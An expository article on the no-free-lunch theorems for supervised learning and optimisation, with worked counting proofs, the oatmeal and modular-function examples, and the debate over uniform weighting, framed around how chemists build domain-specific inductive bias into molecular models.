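# The no-free-lunch theorem and the case for domain-specific inductive bias in machine learning

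## Learning from examples, inductive bias and the argument for domain knowledge

Cullen Schaffer and David Wolpert published the no-free-lunch theorems for machine learning in the 1990s. In their best-known form, no program that learns from examples predicts unseen cases better than any other when every logically possible problem counts equally. Scientists often cite the theorems to explain why they built knowledge of their field into a model instead of having it learn everything from the data. Chemists have long done this and measured the gains, so most of the evidence below comes from chemistry.

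### Two rules that fit the same data

A *learner* is a procedure that takes labelled examples, called the *training set*, and returns a rule, usually called a model, for labelling new cases. In chemistry, an example might be a molecule labelled with its measured solubility. A rule *generalises* if it does well on cases outside the training set. This is harder than reproducing the training labels, which a lookup table can do perfectly without being able to label a new molecule.

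Wolpert preferred to measure *off-training-set error*, the error rate on cases that were not among the training examples. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) point out in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* that this departs from the usual practice in learning theory, which is to measure error over all possible cases, including the training examples. The two measures are nearly equal when there are so many possible cases that a training example almost never recurs.

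Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, illustrate the difficulty with a small example. An unknown function maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. In the three training examples, it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8, and 11 to 11. The task is to predict where it maps 0.

One rule that fits is f₁(x) = x, which predicts 0. Another is f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), reduced to its remainder after division by 19. The product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so f₂ also matches all three examples. At 0 the product is −352, which leaves a remainder of 9, so f₂ predicts 9. Altogether 19¹⁶ functions (about 288 quintillion) fit the three examples, and 19¹⁵ of them predict each of the 19 possible answers.

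Almost everyone picks f₁, but it is hard to justify that choice without assuming the answer. The size of the family a rule comes from is not enough to justify it. A learner that chooses from a large family can easily *overfit*, meaning that it matches the training examples and fails elsewhere, and this setting has only 361 straight-line rules but 130,321 cubic ones. However, f₂ also belongs to a family of 361, the cubics that begin x³ − 4x². Preferring low-degree polynomials does not work as a general policy either. Ebtekar and colleagues mention the function that sends 0 through 9 to 0 and every larger input to 10. This function is very simple, but a low-degree polynomial fits it badly.

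A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it prefer one rule over another when both fit the examples equally well. The term is neutral here. A *hard* bias excludes some rules altogether. For example, a learner restricted to straight lines will never return f₂, however much evidence supports it. A *soft* bias only makes some rules less preferred. A learner that allows cubics but penalizes the extra terms would start with f₁ and switch to f₂ once enough examples contradicted f₁.

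### Hume, Mitchell and the theorems of the 1990s

David Hume raised this problem in 1739 in *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature*, where he asked what entitles anyone to move from observed cases to unobserved ones. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the argument with Hume's example of bread. All the bread you have eaten has nourished you, and you expect the next piece to do the same. That expectation relies on the principle that unseen cases resemble seen ones. Pure logic cannot prove the principle, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. Experience cannot prove it either, because any argument from past experience to future cases already assumes it. In Hume's words, we "suppose, but are never able to prove" the resemblance. He attributed the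 expectation to custom, which carries the mind from one case to the next, and did not conclude that people should give it up. In the vocabulary above, custom is an inductive bias.

Tom Mitchell brought the point into machine learning in a 1980 technical report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. Mitchell considered a learner that keeps every generalisation consistent with its examples and classifies each new case by majority vote among them. If the learner can express every possible set of cases, exactly half of the remaining generalisations include any given unseen case. The vote is therefore always a tie, and the learner does no better than a program that only stores its examples. Mitchell defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples, and Gordon and desJardins broadened this definition in a 1995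 survey. Mitchell also listed possible sources of defensible bias, including factual knowledge of the domain and its main rival, a preference for simplicity.

Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, proved that good performance in some learning situations must come with an equal amount of bad performance in others. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, showed that for any two learners there are, loosely speaking, as many problems on which the first has the lower error on examples outside the training set as problems on which the second does. This applies even to cross-validation, the standard way to choose between learners, which holds back part of the training data and keeps whichever learner does best on it. Over all possible problems, cross-validation has no advantage over anti-cross-validation, which keeps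 whichever learner does worst. These results weight every logically possible problem equally, an assumption called *uniform weighting*, and much of the dispute about what the theorems mean is about that assumption.

### The argument in three steps

The reasoning that leads from the theorems to a chemist's or physicist's choice of model goes roughly like this:

1. No learner is better than another over all problems.
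2. Real fields are structured. The problems that come up in them are not a random draw from all possible problems, and seen cases carry information about unseen ones.
3. So build the structure of the field into the model.

People often state only the last part of the argument. McGibbon, Shave and colleagues (2023), in *From intuition to AI*, a review of how drug researchers represent molecules, write that the skill in machine learning often lies in matching a problem to an algorithm with a helpful inductive bias. They add that flexible models often need more data than models with a narrower range of possible rules. In physics, *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) describes architectures with built-in symmetries, such as rotational symmetry, as a way to generalise better.

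Step 1 is mathematics. Step 2 is a claim about the world that hardly anyone denies, though how much structure there is, and of what kind, remains open. Step 3 is advice to a designer, and it doesn't follow from the first two alone, because a learner might pick up a field's structure from a large body of data or through a bias that isn't specific to the field.

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that every learner needs a bias from outside the data, but they observe that methods based on specialised assumptions have not scaled well. They cite Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", which argues that building in human ideas of how thinking works fails in the long run. In their example from computer vision, convolutional networks beat systems with hand-designed visual features, even though the networks assume little more than that a pattern means the same thing anywhere in an image. Models with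 even less built in have since largely replaced convolutional networks. Ebtekar and colleagues favour a general bias toward short programs, so people who accept the same theorems can still give opposite design advice.

Recent results in chemistry do not clearly settle the matter either. *General-purpose foundation models surpass specialized ones on chemical property prediction tasks* (2026) compares models trained mainly on molecular structures with general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra. The general-purpose models received a property's name and units along with some example molecules, and had to predict the property for new molecules. They did better than the specialised models where data were scarce. Quantities that chemists had designed by hand also beat the specialised models, and the paper attributes the general-purpose models' success to the chemical facts and laws in their training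 text. Domain knowledge may therefore have helped in both cases, through the chemists' designs in one and the training text in the other.

Each section below covers one kind of evidence, starting with the proofs and ending with systems in daily use, and explains which step it is relevant to. For example, an experiment in which a chemical constraint improves accuracy supports step 3 for that task and amount of data, but is irrelevant to step 1.

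### How a molecule reaches a model

A computer has no direct access to a molecule, so somebody has to decide how to write it down. Three ways are common.

The most compact representation is a string of text. McGibbon and colleagues give the example of the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol), which is `CC(=O)Nc1ccc(O)cc1` in SMILES notation. Letters stand for atoms, with lower case for atoms in an aromatic ring. The equals sign is a double bond, parentheses enclose a side branch, and the paired 1s mark where the ring closes. Most hydrogen atoms are left implicit. The same molecule can have many valid strings. For example, `Oc1ccc(NC(C)=O)cc1` is also acetaminophen, read from the other end.

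The second way is a graph, in which atoms are points and bonds are the lines between them. Leaving hydrogen aside, acetaminophen has 11 atoms and 11 bonds. A graph has no reading direction, so it avoids the problem of synonymous strings. Like the string, it usually records which atoms are bonded but very little about the molecule's three-dimensional shape.

Describing a molecule's shape requires 3D coordinates, three numbers for each atom. Acetaminophen has 20 atoms, including its hydrogens, so 60 numbers specify one arrangement of them. Drug researchers often work without coordinates because coordinates take a lot of work to measure or compute, and a flexible molecule has many arrangements.

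Some tasks require atomic positions. An *interatomic potential* is a function that gives the energy of a set of atoms, and the forces on them, from their types and positions. Chemists use one to simulate how matter moves. They compute the forces, shift every atom a tiny distance accordingly, and repeat, perhaps millions of times. Quantum-mechanical calculations can supply the energies and forces, but they require too much computation for long simulations of large systems. A machine-learned potential is trained on a set of these calculations to approximate their results with a fraction of the computation.

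Rotating the molecule may change all 60 coordinates, but it doesn't change the chemistry, so the energy should stay the same. An output that does not change when the input is transformed is *invariant*. If x is the positions and R is a rotation, invariance of the energy E means E(Rx) = E(x). The forces have directions, so they should rotate with the molecule. An output that changes in step with the input is *equivariant*, which for the forces F means F(Rx) = R F(x). The force on an atom is the rate at which the energy falls as the atom moves, so a model that computes an invariant energy and differentiates it gets equivariant forces automatically.

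### Where the knowledge goes in

*Domain knowledge* means facts about a field that people know before seeing the training data. *Informed Machine Learning* (2019), a survey of ways to combine such knowledge with data, also requires the knowledge to exist separately from the data. A designer can add it in three places: the input features, the architecture, and the training data or loss.

The oldest way to build domain knowledge into a learner in chemistry is through its input. A *descriptor* is a number computed from a molecule by a rule that experts chose, such as its weight, its count of rings, or logP, which measures how readily a compound dissolves in an oily solvent compared with water. Chemists have designed descriptors since the 1960s and had proposed thousands by 2000, according to McGibbon and colleagues. A *fingerprint* is a list of bits or counts that records which small substructures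 a molecule contains. Either can act as a hard bias, even if no one describes it that way. If two molecules have identical fingerprints, a learner that receives only the fingerprint must make the same prediction for both, even if one is a drug and the other is a poison.

The architecture is the fixed layout of a model's computations, which training does not alter. In interatomic potentials, the standard chemical example, a designer can arrange these computations so that the predicted energy cannot change under rotation, whatever the model's parameter values. Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues (2026), in *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences*, describe such symmetries as hard restrictions and recommend them where the governing equations are known. They think flexible models with soft biases are more suitable where hidden factors dominate, as in much laboratory chemistry. A model is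 *unconstrained* with respect to a symmetry or law if its architecture does not force it to obey that symmetry or law.

An unconstrained model can still learn a symmetry from the training data. *Data augmentation* adds transformed copies of the training examples, such as the same molecule in many orientations, each labelled with the same energy. For text, the equivalent is giving the model several SMILES strings for one compound. Alampara and colleagues report that Esben Bjerrum did this for a model that predicts a molecular property, and that averaging the predictions over several strings improved the results by at least 10% over using a single string.

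The *loss* is the quantity that training minimizes, normally a measure of the gap between predictions and true labels. *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge* (2021) explains that a designer can add a term to the loss that carries outside knowledge. *Improving the accuracy and generalizability of molecular property regression models* (2025) does this with rules for how a property changes when one piece of a molecule replaces another. The added term constrains the model's partial derivatives, which measure how fast its prediction changes as one input changes and the others stay fixed. One test property was molecular weight, which is the sum of the weights of a molecule's atoms. Even so, predictions were clearly wrong for molecules of 400 daltons or more, which lay outside the range of the training data, and the constraint improved accuracy. According to the paper, the benefit of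 human-supplied bias shrinks as data accumulate, and with enough data a more strongly biased model becomes less accurate than a less biased one.

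## The no-free-lunch theorems and their proofs

The no-free-lunch theorems for learning all rest on one short counting argument. Ebtekar and colleagues give it for functions from a finite set of n inputs to a finite set of k labels. This setting covers any task in which a computer stores each input and each label in a fixed number of bits.

### The counting argument

Such a function is a table with one row for each of the n inputs. Each row can hold any of the k labels, so there are kⁿ functions. If a learner has seen the labels of m inputs, where m is less than n, those m rows are fixed and the other n − m are free, so kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the data. Fixing the label of one unseen input as well leaves kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ functions, whichever label is chosen. Each possible label of an unseen input therefore occurs in exactly 1/k of the functions that fit the data.

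The learner cannot distinguish between functions that produce the same training set, so it has to make the same guess for all of them. At an unseen input, that guess is right for one in k of these functions, where k is the number of possible labels. A cleverer learner may be right for different functions, but only for the same number of them.

In the earlier example, with n = k = 19 and m = 3, the formula gives 19¹⁶ functions that fit the training examples. Two of them were f₁(x) = x and the cubic f₂, which adds the product (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) to f₁. They disagree on every unseen input because 19 is prime, so the product is divisible by 19 only at the training inputs 4, 8 and 11. A learner that returns f₁ therefore makes no errors if f₁ is the true function and gets all 16 unseen inputs wrong if f₂ is, while the reverse holds for a learner that returns f₂. Averaged over all 19¹⁶ functions,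 both learners are wrong on 18/19 of the unseen inputs, or about 95%, the same as random guessing.

Standard statistical methods do not help. A Bayesian gives each function a probability and updates it as data arrive. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that if all the functions start out equally probable, the ones that fit the data stay equally probable. Each possible value at 0 then still has probability 1/19.

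Another approach is to pick a random function that fits the training data, test it on some held-back inputs, and repeat until one passes. With three held-back inputs, about one function in 19³ = 6,859 passes. On the remaining 13 inputs, the function that passed still does no better than chance.

### Eight bowls of oatmeal

Sterkenburg and Grünwald give an example small enough to write out in full. A bowl of oatmeal is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are eight possible bowls. Each is either tasty (T) or not (N), and the three features determine which. A learner has seen six of the eight bowls with their labels and must label the other two. By the formula, 2⁸⁻⁶ = 4 labellings remain possible.

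Suppose all six bowls so far were N. One learner extrapolates and guesses N for both unseen bowls. Another guesses N for the first and T for the second, for no apparent reason. Their error rates on the two unseen bowls are:

| True labels of the unseen bowls | Error of the guess N, N | Error of the guess N, T |
|---|---|---|
| N, N | 0 | 1/2 |
| N, T | 1/2 | 0 |
| T, N | 1/2 | 1 |
| T, T | 1 | 1/2 |

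Each learner has an error of 0 in one case, 1/2 in two cases and 1 in one case. The same is true of the guesses T, N and T, T. The learners therefore have the same distribution of errors as well as the same average.

This holds for any number of unseen cases. With two labels and u unseen cases, the number of labellings on which a learner makes exactly j errors is the number of ways to choose j cases out of u. With 20 unseen cases there are 1,048,576 labellings. Any learner gets all 20 cases right on one of them and has an error rate of 25% or less on 21,700, so under uniform weighting its chance of an error rate that low is about 2%.

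Feedback between guesses makes no difference either. In a second version, the learner guesses each morning whether today's bowl will be tasty and then finds out. A learner here is a rule that uses the results of the previous days to guess today's. Over three days there are eight possible sequences of bowls and 2⁷ = 128 possible learners. Each learner makes no errors on one sequence, one error on three, two on three, and three on one.

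### The Wolpert–Schaffer theorem

The counting argument assumes that an input fully determines its label. Real measurements are noisy, and the same compound can pass a test one day and fail it the next. The theorem that Wolpert and Schaffer proved allows for noise. Wolpert recounts in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that Schaffer worked from a preprint of Wolpert's 1996 paper, which is how Schaffer's version came out first, in 1994.

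Sterkenburg and Grünwald give a precise statement for two labels, 0 and 1. The set of inputs is finite or countable, and the training inputs come independently from a probability distribution over it, which can be any distribution at all. Each input x has its own probability p(x) of carrying the label 1. Uniform weighting means that each p(x) is itself a random number, drawn evenly from the interval between 0 and 1 and independently of the others. Then, for every learner and every training set size that leaves some inputs unseen,

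expected off-training-set error = 1/2.

To prove this, fix a training set and an unseen input x. The training set carries information about p only at the inputs it contains. Since p(x) is independent of p at those inputs, it is still spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an average of 1/2. A guess of either 0 or 1 is therefore wrong with probability 1/2. This is true for every unseen input and every training set, so the expected error is still 1/2 after taking any weighted average over unseen inputs and then averaging over training sets.

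*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proves a noise-free version of the theorem for any number of labels. With k labels, every learner has an expected off-training-set error of (k − 1)/k, which is 18/19 in the number example and 1/2 in the oatmeal example.

The theorem depends on three conditions, and the equality can fail if any one of them is dropped.

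**Uniform weighting.** The proof relies mainly on the independence of labels under uniform weighting. Two molecules that differ by a single atom, for example, have labels as unrelated as those of any other two, so measuring one compound gives no information about any other. People disagree about whether there is any reason to weight problems this way, and some other weightings give the same result.

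Off-training-set error counts only the cases a learner has not seen. If the seen cases count as well, a learner can lower its error by remembering their labels. Suppose all eight bowls of oatmeal are equally likely to appear at test time. A learner that repeats the six labels it has seen and guesses the other two has an expected error of 1/8. A learner that reverses those six labels and guesses the other two has an expected error of 7/8. On the two unseen bowls, both have an expected error of 1/2.

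The difference is tiny when there are many possible inputs. Sterkenburg and Grünwald bound it for inputs made up of yes-or-no features, with all combinations equally likely. With 40 features and fewer than a million training examples, the two expected errors differ by less than about one in a million.

**0/1 loss** counts every wrong answer as one error, however wrong it is. The proof requires a scoring rule under which all guesses do equally badly when every label is equally likely, and many common rules lack this property. Suppose a chemist grades solubility as 0, 1 or 2 and scores a prediction by the square of its distance from the truth. If the three grades are equally likely, the average penalty is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2/3 for a guess of 1 and (0 + 1 + 4)/3 = 5/3 for a guess of 0. A learner that always guesses 1 therefore beats one that always guesses 0, even under uniform weighting.

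Weighting errors unequally has the same effect. If missing a toxic compound has a loss of 10 and a false alarm has a loss of 1, then calling everything toxic has an average loss of 1/2, and calling everything safe has an average loss of 5.

This matters for chemistry because solubilities, energies and forces are numbers, and chemists usually score predictions of them by the size of the error. The result that all learners perform equally well on average does not directly carry over to such tasks. This exception has limited use, because under uniform weighting the learner that always guesses the middle grade has the lowest average error, and no amount of data could improve on it. Wolpert showed that even under squared error, any learner does no better on average than a "randomized" version of itself.

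### Cross-validation and anti-cross-validation

To compare cross-validation with anti-cross-validation, Wolpert describes two scientists with the same list of favourite learners. Scientist A picks the learner that does best on held-out data, and scientist B picks the one that does worst. Each then trains the chosen learner on all the data.

Since the list is fixed, each scientist's whole procedure turns a training set into a rule. Each scientist is therefore a learner as the theorem defines it, and both have the same expected error on unseen cases under uniform weighting.

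The oatmeal example shows how this happens. Suppose the list has only two learners, one that labels every bowl T and one that labels every bowl N. Four of the six seen bowls were T, so cross-validation picks "always T", which was wrong twice, and anti-cross-validation picks "always N", which was wrong four times. If the two unseen bowls are both T, cross-validation makes no errors and anti-cross-validation gets both wrong. If both are N, the reverse is true. In the two mixed cases, each gets one wrong.

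In *No Free Lunch for Cross-Validation*, Zhu and Rohwer (1996) used numerical examples to argue that cross-validation, like every other method, does not suit every kind of problem. They did so because many people had regarded it as an exception.

Hardly anyone would choose B's method, and learning theory seems to prove that A's is better. Sterkenburg and Grünwald derive a guarantee for a simple form of cross-validation, which trains each of M candidate learners on half of n examples and uses the other half to choose between them. On every problem, the expected error of the chosen rule exceeds that of the best candidate by at most √(ln M / n), which is about 0.015 for 10 candidates and 10,000 examples. By the same reasoning, the expected error of anti-cross-validation is within 0.015 of the worst candidate's.

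This guarantee is for error over all cases, but with enough possible inputs that is almost the same as off-training-set error. The two methods can still be equally good on average because, under uniform weighting, the best and worst candidates both have errors close to 1/2, so it hardly matters which one a method picks. The guarantee also implies that, in this example, anti-cross-validation can have the lower expected error only on problems where all ten candidates have expected errors within about 0.03 of each other. That fits Wolpert's remark that problems on which B beats A are hard to construct.

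The two methods perform very differently when the list contains one good learner and one bad one. If the best candidate has an error of 0.2 and the worst 0.6, cross-validation has an error of about 0.215 or lower and anti-cross-validation about 0.585 or higher. Cross-validation is therefore better whenever the list contains a learner worth finding, but the guarantee does not show that the list contains one.

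Wolpert also objects that such guarantees fix the true function and average over the training sets it might have produced, whereas a scientist has one training set and does not know the function. In the 1996 paper, Wolpert used this point to show that one cannot infer that the off-training-set error is probably small, even from a large training set, a limited set of rules and a low training error.

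For example, the probability that a single fixed rule fits at least 90 of 100 training examples with random labels is less than one in 10¹⁶. Such misleading fits almost never happen, as learning theory implies. But someone who sees one and is certain that the labels are random has to attribute it to luck and expect the rule to be wrong on the next case with probability 1/2. Anyone less certain would conclude that the labels were not random.

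Wolpert does not suggest giving up cross-validation. Wolpert observes that scientists argue about whether to prefer smooth functions or simple rules, but not about whether to test on held-back data, even though the assumption behind such testing is very hard to state mathematically. Wolpert also suggests a possible justification for cross-validation. Under the theorems, two learners have the same average performance, but one can still win narrowly on many problems and lose heavily on a few. A head-to-head comparison might therefore favour cross-validation, though nobody has proved that it does.

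### A worst-case theorem

A different theorem, now common in textbooks, requires no weighting of problems. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) state it in *Understanding Machine Learning* for tasks with two labels and 0/1 loss, and measure error over all cases.

Take any learner, and any training set size m that is less than half the number of possible inputs. Then there is a task, meaning a distribution over labelled inputs, with these two properties:

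- Some rule f labels every case correctly.
- With probability at least 1/7, the learner's training set leads it to a rule with an error of at least 1/8.

The proof uses random labels only to find one hard task. The outline here is close to Harvey's (2018) short version in *Machine Learning Theory*.

1. Choose 2m of the inputs, make them equally likely, and label each one by tossing a coin.
2. The training set has m examples, so it contains at most half of the 2m inputs. A new test case is therefore unseen with probability at least 1/2.
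3. On an unseen case, the learner's guess is wrong with probability 1/2. Its expected error, averaged over all labellings, is at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.
4. If the average over labellings is at least 1/4, then at least one labelling has an expected error of at least 1/4. Call it f and discard the others.
5. Let q be the probability that the error on this task is above 1/8. No error is larger than 1, so the expected error is at most q + (1 − q)/8. This can only reach 1/4 if q is at least 1/7.

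*No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2026) gives the proof in a form that a computer can check line by line, and confirms these constants.

The bound of 1/4 in step 3 is low because the learner may have seen half of the inputs. An exercise in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's book gives a stronger bound. If there are at least r times as many inputs as training examples, some task has an expected error of at least 1/2 − 1/(2r). For example, a 40-bit fingerprint has about 1.1 trillion possible values. With a million training examples, r is about 1.1 million, and the bound is within a millionth of 1/2.

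Another learner can solve the task that defeats this one. A trivial example ignores its data and always returns f. A less artificial learner has a hard bias. It considers only a list of 10,000 rules that includes f, and returns any rule on the list that fits all the training examples. A rule with an error of 1/8 or more fits 100 independent examples with probability at most (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 in a million. The probability that any such rule on the list fits all 100 examples is therefore below 2%.

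The hard task depends on both the learner and the training set size m. As Sutherland (2024) explains in *Lower Bounds; No Free Lunch*, there need not be a single task on which a learner fails however much data it has. With more data, the learner may succeed on a task it failed before, but some other task will be too hard at the new training set size. Sutherland's version of the theorem also covers learners that make random choices.

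Sutherland extends the theorem to learners with a hard bias. The proof requires only 2m inputs that the allowed rules can label in every possible way. If such inputs exist, m examples are too few to guarantee success, even when the true rule is known to be one of the allowed rules. The size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can label in every way is their *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis.

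For example, suppose a chemist allows only rules of the form "soluble if the molecular weight is below a", for some number a. No such rule can label the lighter of two molecules insoluble and the heavier one soluble, so the VC dimension is 1. The proof does not apply here because it needs a large set of molecules for which every labelling is allowed. It still applies to a hard bias that allows every labelling of such a set.

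The worst-case theorem is weaker than the Wolpert–Schaffer theorem in one respect, because it does not make all learners equal. Sterkenburg and Grünwald consider it the better-supported lesson because it needs no assumption about how often each problem comes up. They also describe results by the philosopher Gordon Belot on predicting infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. For some standards of success, Belot's results show that for every learner there is another that succeeds in all the same cases and more, so some learners are better than others but none is best.

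The versions compare as follows:

| Version | Weighting of problems | Error measured | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting argument (Ebtekar and colleagues) | None | None | Each label of an unseen input occurs in 1/k of the functions that fit the data |
| Wolpert–Schaffer, two labels, noise allowed | Uniform | 0/1 loss on unseen cases | Every learner has an expected error of exactly 1/2 |
| Lattimore and Hutter, k labels, no noise | Uniform | 0/1 loss on unseen cases | Every learner has an expected error of exactly (k − 1)/k |
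| Worst case (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David), two labels | None | 0/1 loss on all cases | Every learner fails on some task that another learner solves |

### The 1997 theorem on optimisation

Papers on learning often cite the wrong theorem, a 1997 result by Wolpert and William Macready in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. It is about searching for an input with a good value, such as the molecule that binds most tightly to a protein. A search algorithm uses the values found so far to choose the next input to evaluate. Averaged over all possible functions, every search algorithm performs equally well after the same number of evaluations, not counting repeats. When the goal is a low value, for example, an algorithm that moves toward higher values does as well on average as one that moves toward lower values. Unlike the learning theorem, this one holds for any measure of performance that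 depends only on the values found. Unlike a learning algorithm, a search algorithm also chooses its own data and never has to predict the value of an input it has not tried. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call the 1997 theorems "rather different" from their own. For a model that predicts solubility, the relevant results are those of Wolpert in 1996 and Schaffer in 1994, or the worst-case theorem.

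## Which sets of problems the theorems cover

The Wolpert–Schaffer theorem covers all logically possible problems, weighted equally. The problems chemists work on are a small part of that set, and under some weightings, one learner does much better than another.

### What uniform weighting assumes

Rao, Gordon and Spears (1995) raised the main objection in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?* They argued that uniform weighting is "the definition of a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible".

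Under uniform weighting, labels are independent, so the seen labels never change the probability of an unseen one. Even after a million compounds have all proved insoluble, the next is still as likely to be soluble as not. The theorem therefore shows only that all learners are equally good when seen labels carry no information about unseen ones.

Uniform weighting is a strong assumption, though it may look like no assumption at all. Someone who adopts it is more than 99.8% sure that between 450 and 550 of the next 1,000 compounds are soluble. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, who calls people with this view "strongly biased" because they are certain in advance that the world is irregular.

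There is also more than one way to count possibilities equally. In the oatmeal example, a learner has seen six of eight bowls, and suppose that all six were not tasty (N). One option is to give equal weight to all 256 labellings of the eight bowls. Another is to give equal weight to the nine possible totals of tasty bowls, from 0 to 8, and then divide each total's share equally among the labellings that have it. The two options give these probabilities for the unseen bowls:

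| Labels of the unseen bowls | Equal weight on labellings | Equal weight on totals |
|---|---|---|
| N, N | 25% | 77.8% |
| N, T | 25% | 9.7% |
| T, N | 25% | 9.7% |
| T, T | 25% | 2.8% |

With equal weight on totals, each unseen bowl is N with probability 7/8. A learner that guesses N for both has an expected error of 1/8, compared with 7/8 for one that guesses T for both. This weighting is a *structured domain*, a set or weighting of problems in which seen cases carry information about unseen ones.

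A weighting can be non-uniform and still make all learners equal. Suppose only the 128 labellings with an even number of tasty bowls are possible. After six N bowls, the other two are either both N or both T, with equal probability. Each one is still N with probability 1/2, so every learner has an expected error of 1/2. Knowing that the number is even helps only a learner that has seen seven bowls, which can then work out the eighth.

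All learners are equal at every training set size only if all labellings have equal weight. When seven of the eight bowls have been seen, the last one must be N with probability 1/2, so any two labellings that differ in a single bowl must have equal weight. Changing one bowl at a time turns any labelling into any other, so all 256 must have equal weight.

### Who has to justify the weighting

Wolpert did not claim that real problems follow a uniform weighting, and the 1996 paper gives non-uniformity as the reason some learners do better in practice. In reply to the objection, Wolpert argued that non-uniform weightings favour learner B over learner A as often as the reverse. For example, if exactly two of the eight bowls are tasty and the first six are N, the correct guess for both of the others is T. So, according to Wolpert, a user who shows that the true weighting is non-uniform must still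 show that their learner beats random guessing under it.

Wolpert's 2020 chapter proves that all search algorithms also perform equally well when averaged over every possible weighting of the functions. If every weighting counts equally, then by symmetry no function has a higher average weight than any other, so the average weighting is uniform. Wolpert had used a similar result in 1996 to argue that uniform weighting is "the average case" and not a pathological one.

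Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the same problem recurs, since someone now has to explain why all weightings should count equally. They think Wolpert's critics were wrong to accept the burden of proof and should have asked him to justify the uniform weighting instead. Rao and colleagues conjectured that our world has strong regularities, and Giraud-Carrier and Provost proposed in 2005 that machine learning rests on a "weak assumption" that problems arrive non-uniformly. Wolpert would agree with both claims, but neither is a formal justification.

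They also doubt that assigning probabilities to learning problems makes sense at all. If the probabilities are degrees of belief, there is no obvious reason for them to be uniform, and philosophers and statisticians long ago gave up the idea that ignorance requires equal probabilities. The two ways of counting bowls show one difficulty with that idea. If the probabilities are physical chances, as Wolpert seems to intend, someone has to explain what process generates learning problems with those chances.

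The two sides disagree less than this exchange suggests. Wolpert writes in 2020 that the theorems should not be read as advocating a uniform distribution, which is only a tool for proving other results. In 1992 he argued more modestly that we cannot work out how to generalise by pure reasoning, because it cannot rule out a random universe. Only the stronger claim, that all learners are equally good on average, requires a weighting of problems, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald are right that nobody has justified that weighting.

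Ebtekar and colleagues show that the counting argument also rules out settling the matter by looking at the problems people have met so far. Each past problem can be treated as one training example, with the whole function as its label. However many problems a learner has seen, every possible function occurs equally often as the next one among the sequences of problems consistent with those it has seen.

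In a toy model of evolution, selection can strengthen a bias that the population already has, but cannot produce one from a uniform population. Each creature carries a fixed function on the numbers 0 to 18, and survives a day only if its function returns that day's number unchanged. The numbers on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11. If every function is equally common at the start, only 1 in 19 of the remaining creatures survives a new number on the fourth day, which is no better than chance. The remaining creatures do better if functions that are easy to compute are more common at the start.

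This is Hume's problem of induction, and it gives a chemist no more reason to doubt that the field is structured than to doubt that bread is nourishing.

### Closure under permutation

In a search problem, an algorithm tries inputs one at a time to find a good one. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved in 2001 that, when all functions in a set count equally, all search algorithms perform equally well on it if and only if the set is *closed under permutation*. This means that shuffling a function's values among the inputs always gives a function in the set. As in the 1997 theorem, repeated tries of the same input don't count.

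Suppose that exactly one of four molecules binds to a protein. There are four such functions, one for each possible binder, and shuffling the molecules turns each function into one of the four. A search in any order finds the binder on the first try for one function, on the second for another, and so on, so it needs 2.5 tries on average. Now suppose that molecule 4 cannot be the binder. The remaining three functions are not closed under permutation, so the order matters. A search that leaves molecule 4 until last needs 2 tries on average, and one that starts with it needs 3.

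Igel and Toussaint show in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that if g of N inputs are good, and every arrangement of them is equally likely, any search needs (N + 1)/(g + 1) tries on average to find the first good one. With nine binders among a million molecules, that is about 100,000 tries. They also extend the theorem to functions with unequal weights. All search algorithms then perform equally on average if and only if any two functions that are shuffles of each other have the same weight.

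This condition is not enough to make all learners perform equally well on average. Giving equal weight to each total number of tasty bowls satisfies it, because all labellings with the same total have the same weight. Every search for a tasty bowl then does equally well on average, but guessing N for both unseen bowls is still much better than guessing T. The six N bowls are evidence that tasty bowls are rare, which helps a learner predict the unseen labels. They don't help a search, because they are not evidence that one unseen bowl is more likely to be tasty than the other.

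#### How many sets are closed

*On classes of functions for which No Free Lunch results hold* (Igel and Toussaint, 2003) counts the closed sets. Two functions are shuffles of each other exactly when they take each value on the same number of inputs. Functions therefore fall into groups, and a closed set contains either all of a group or none of it.

With 3 inputs and 2 values, there are 2³ = 8 functions. They form four groups, with zero, one, two or three 1s. Choosing at least one of the four groups gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 closed sets, out of 2⁸ − 1 = 255 non-empty sets in all. The fraction falls very quickly as the number of inputs grows:

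| Inputs (2 values each) | Functions | Groups | Closed non-empty sets | All non-empty sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 15 | 255 |
| 4 | 16 | 5 | 31 | 65,535 |
| 8 | 256 | 9 | 511 | about 10⁷⁷ |

For n inputs and k values, the number of groups is the binomial coefficient C(n + k − 1, n).

Igel and Toussaint say that, with a probability close to one, the theorem does not cover a set of problems chosen uniformly from all possible sets. In *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, McDermott (2019) objects that there is no reason to think real problems arise that way. Choosing sets of problems uniformly is the same kind of assumption as weighting individual problems uniformly. McDermott also quotes a remark by Whitley and Watson that any particular set of problems is vanishingly unlikely by this standard. With eight inputs, each set, including the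 one chemists actually face, has a probability of about 1 in 10⁷⁷.

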